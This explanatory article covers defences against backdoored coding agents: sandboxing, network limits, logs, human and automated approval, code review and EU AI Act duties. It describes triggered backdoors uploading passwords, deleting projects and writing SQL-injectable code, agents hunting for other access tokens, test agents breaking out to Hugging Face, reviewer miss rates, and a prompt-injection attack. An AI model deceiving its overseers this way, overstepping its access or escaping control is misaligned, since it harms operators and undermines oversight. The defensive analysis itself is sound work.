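### Where the password upload would stop

The developer had asked for a list of to-do notes. For that job, the agent needed to read one project and needed no network connection at all. Each measure would have affected the upload at a different point:

| Measure | What happens to the upload |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | The command runs, but the operating system refuses to open the password file |
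| Isolated environment | The command finds no password file, because the environment holds only a copy of the project |
| Restricted outbound traffic | The command reads the file, but the connection to the stranger's server fails |
| Approval for high-impact actions | The harness holds the command until a person has looked at it |
| Logs and saved copies | The upload succeeds, but the company can find out when it happened and which passwords to change |

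Least privilege is harder to apply to a coding agent than it appears from the table. The agent can usually run commands, which lets it do nearly anything its account can do, so removing its other tools achieves little. The company has to restrict the account itself. It also has to consider other people's credentials, because an agent with a modest account can still do a great deal if someone has left a more powerful password in an old file. Two cases adapted from Anthropic's incident log involved models that nobody had tampered with. In one, an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens, which might have belonged to a different task. In the other, an agent tried to change the structure of a live database.

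An isolated environment avoids much of this by leaving the sensitive material out. It also protects against payloads that need no network. One of the backdoors that Syros and colleagues planted deleted the project the agent was working on, and in an isolated environment it would have deleted only a copy. Anthropic describes its own sandbox as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Isolation can also fail, as it did when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking part in an internal security test broke into Hugging Face. A fixed command wouldn't search for a way out of the environment as those agents did, but a script that it downloads might.

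Restricting outbound traffic usually means listing the addresses the agent may contact and blocking the rest. This works well against most of the payloads in the research, which depend on reaching the attacker's server. The weak point is any approved site that accepts material from the public. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that tried to share a script for debugging by posting it on Gist, a GitHub service for publishing short pieces of text. A company that keeps its code on GitHub might well have allowed the connection. An attacker who expects such lists can choose a popular site in advance, so the company would also have to control which accounts on that site the agent can send to.

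Logs and saved copies don't prevent damage, but they determine how much of it the company can repair. The company has to store them where the agent can't alter them, because a payload that can delete a project may also be able to delete the record of its own commands. If the company has a copy from an hour before the deletion, it loses only about an hour of work. It can also limit the harm from uploaded credentials by using ones that expire after an hour.

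Several measures together protect better than one, but by less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. Suppose one company in ten has a gap in its file permissions that would let the payload through, and one in ten has such a gap in its network rules. If the gaps are unrelated, one company in a hundred has both. In practice, the same administrator often sets up both systems, so the gaps may occur together, and the share could be as high as one in ten.

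### Saving human approval for a few actions

Most of what an agent does is harmless or easy to undo, so a company can let those actions run and ask a person about the others. According to *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Anthropic's products let users choose whether to always allow each kind of action, require approval for it or block it. A user might let the agent read a calendar at any time but require approval before it sends an invitation.

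Asking a person to approve only irreversible actions takes much less of their attention. An agent that does fifty tasks a day with ten tool calls each makes 500 calls. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of its customers' agents' calls were irreversible. At that rate, a person would see four requests a day and could review them in eight minutes, at two minutes each. Approving all 500 calls at five seconds each would take about 42 minutes, and the upload would be one prompt among hundreds, which a tired person could easily approve without checking.

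For this to work, fixed rules have to determine which actions count as high-impact, because a backdoored model that labels its own actions can label the upload as routine. The rules might cover anything that sends data outside the company, deletes something that has no saved copy, spends money or changes permissions. Microsoft's guidance gives running commands as an example of a high-impact call, but coding agents run commands all day, so requiring approval for every command would again produce too many approval prompts. It makes more sense to let commands run freely inside an isolated environment and require approval only when they affect something outside it.

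Having users approve a whole plan also reduces the number of prompts. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the agent sets out what it intends to do, and the user edits or approves the plan before work begins. Anthropic finds that users mostly want to judge the overall strategy, which seems right for catching misunderstandings but offers little protection from a backdoor. If the agent had written its plan before listing the project's files, the folder name would not yet have been in the context, and the plan would have contained nothing malicious. Even with the trigger present, the plan might omit the upload, as the replies did in *SilentCall*. The approver has to see the command that will run rather than the agent's account of it.

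### Error rates of automated review

Software can also review actions before they run. Anthropic tested its approval software on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had done more than the user authorised, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to places it shouldn't go. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overreaching actions could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

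If a company's agent makes 500 calls a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would mean about two unnecessary blocks a day, which is tolerable. The password upload most resembles the synthetic attempts, so 5.7% looks like the relevant miss rate. But Anthropic reports no test on backdoored models, and an attacker could try many payloads against the same software, then publish a model that uses one the software misses. Anthropic considers the software a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run agents without any approval, but arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully. Anthropic doesn't recommend using it to replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

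The reviewer is also a language model, and it could have a backdoor too. LevelBlue raises the possibility that a trigger could make a model acting as a judge approve something it should reject. If the company in the example had used its downloaded checkpoint both to do the work and to review it, the attacker would have controlled both. A backdoor that makes a model upload files wouldn't automatically make it approve uploads, but an attacker who expected the model to review its own work could train it to do both. A reviewer from a different developer wouldn't share the checkpoint, but it might have learned from the same poisoned public text.

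### A payload made of permitted actions

Permissions and network rules can block actions that a task doesn't need, but not sabotage of the task itself. Suppose a developer asks the agent for a function that saves visitors' messages in a database. The agent has to edit a project file to do this, so the company has given it permission. A backdoored model can use that permission to write a function with a security flaw. It opens no forbidden file and contacts no server, and the edit looks ordinary in the log.

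Anthropic has published an example from one of the models in *Sleeper Agents*, which it asked to complete a function of this kind. The code the model wrote when triggered was nearly identical to the secure version but allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker types text into something like a web form and the database runs part of it as a command. Anthropic notes that a reader would need to know about this kind of attack to see the problem, and expects such flaws to become harder to detect as models become more capable.

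If a backdoored model writes a flawed program, the damage comes when the company puts that program on its website. The program then runs with the website's permissions, so the limits on the agent don't restrict it. An attacker, or anyone else, who knows which flaw the model tends to write can look for it.

The main defence here is independent code review, in which a person or system other than the model that wrote the code examines it before it goes into use. Programs that search for known weaknesses are useful against SQL injection, which tends to follow familiar patterns. They are much less useful against mistakes that depend on the program's purpose, such as a page that shows an invoice without checking whether it belongs to the person asking. A reviewer who knows the business is more likely to notice that kind of mistake.

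It is uncertain how good that chance is. If reviewers are as short of time as those at the company He and colleagues studied, their approval may mean very little. A company with limited time would do better to read the code for logins, payments and databases closely, and let software check more of the rest, than to skim everything.

An insecure piece of code is also much weaker evidence of a backdoor than an upload of the password file to a stranger, because people and unaltered models write insecure code all the time, while the upload is hard to explain innocently. A reviewer will probably correct the flaw and move on, and the model will write another the next time the trigger appears. It is therefore worth recording which model wrote which code, so that if someone later discovers the checkpoint's backdoor, the company can at least find all the code that needs a second review.

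Least privilege can reduce the harm here too, if the company applies it to the finished program. The function that saves messages needs a database account that can add messages. If that account can't read customer records, someone who exploits the flaw can't read them through it.

### Should anyone deploy agents on these terms?

Microsoft assumes in its guidance that companies will use agents, and concentrates on containing them. ITPro quotes its reasons: agents now often run unattended with privileged access, and a triggered agent carries out the attacker's command with whatever access it has. Both are reasons to reduce an agent's access, which a company can do without giving up the agent. Reducing access adds maintenance and delays, and stops the agent from doing some tasks. Some risk also remains from gaps in the limits and from payloads such as insecure code. Microsoft sells AI services,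 so it benefits if companies believe they can use agents safely.

The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, disagrees. In a 2026 brief, it advises organisations not to use agents in sensitive settings such as cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure. Its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf demonstrated an attack on agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI. When a user asked an agent to check a stranger's code for security problems, instructions hidden in that code could make the agent run malicious commands on the user's own computer. The agents' existing safeguards didn't prevent it. The institute attributes the problem to the design of language models, which can't reliably separate instructions from the material they process, and argues that restricting an agent's autonomy can't fully make up for this.

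The institute also regards human oversight as insufficient. People under time pressure tend to accept what a machine proposes, which psychologists call automation bias, and they tire of requests for approval. The institute therefore discourages even the more restricted deployments where the people in charge are likely to approve actions without thinking.

This evidence is about prompt injection, and only part of it applies to backdoors. The argument about instructions and data doesn't, because a backdoor needs no outside instructions. The argument about tired approvers applies equally to both. The brief's general warning is arguably too lenient for backdoors. It covers agents that process untrusted data and can also run arbitrary code or reach critical systems, but a folder name in a company's own trusted project can set off a backdoor.

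In another respect, the warning is very broad. Nearly every coding agent runs commands and reads code written by strangers, so a company that followed the advice would have to give up most of what it uses coding agents for. The company in the example would not have needed to go that far, because its agent could have listed to-do notes without a network connection. A few restrictions would have stopped the upload with almost no effect on the work.

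The institute's case is much stronger where the job requires dangerous permissions. An agent that defends a power company's network may need to disconnect machines and change security settings within seconds. A payload that shut down the network would need the same permissions, so least privilege would do little to stop it, and waiting for approval would give up the speed that made the agent attractive. If one failure could cut off a city's electricity, the power company would want good evidence that failures are very rare, and nobody has that evidence for backdoors. Without the agent, though, the defenders would work more slowly and check less code, while attackers could still use agents of their own.

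### What European law requires

The EU AI Act requires some of these precautions for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many of those used in recruitment, credit scoring and the operation of critical infrastructure. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and interrupt it. The required oversight depends on the system's risk, autonomy and context, and the article doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. A provider could therefore meet some of its requirements with a stop button, which would be too slow to prevent an upload.

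Article 15 of the EU AI Act is more relevant to backdoors. It requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control attacks that manipulate a system's training data (data poisoning) or its pretrained components (model poisoning). The article doesn't prescribe particular tests, and it can't sensibly require proof that a model has no backdoor, because no existing test can provide it.

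Neither article applies to these systems yet. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an EU amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

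Even then, the duties will not cover many of the agents discussed here. A coding agent at a small software company is unlikely to count as high-risk, and the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which are among the uses that most concern the AI Now Institute. But an agent used as a safety component in a power grid would have to comply from December 2027.
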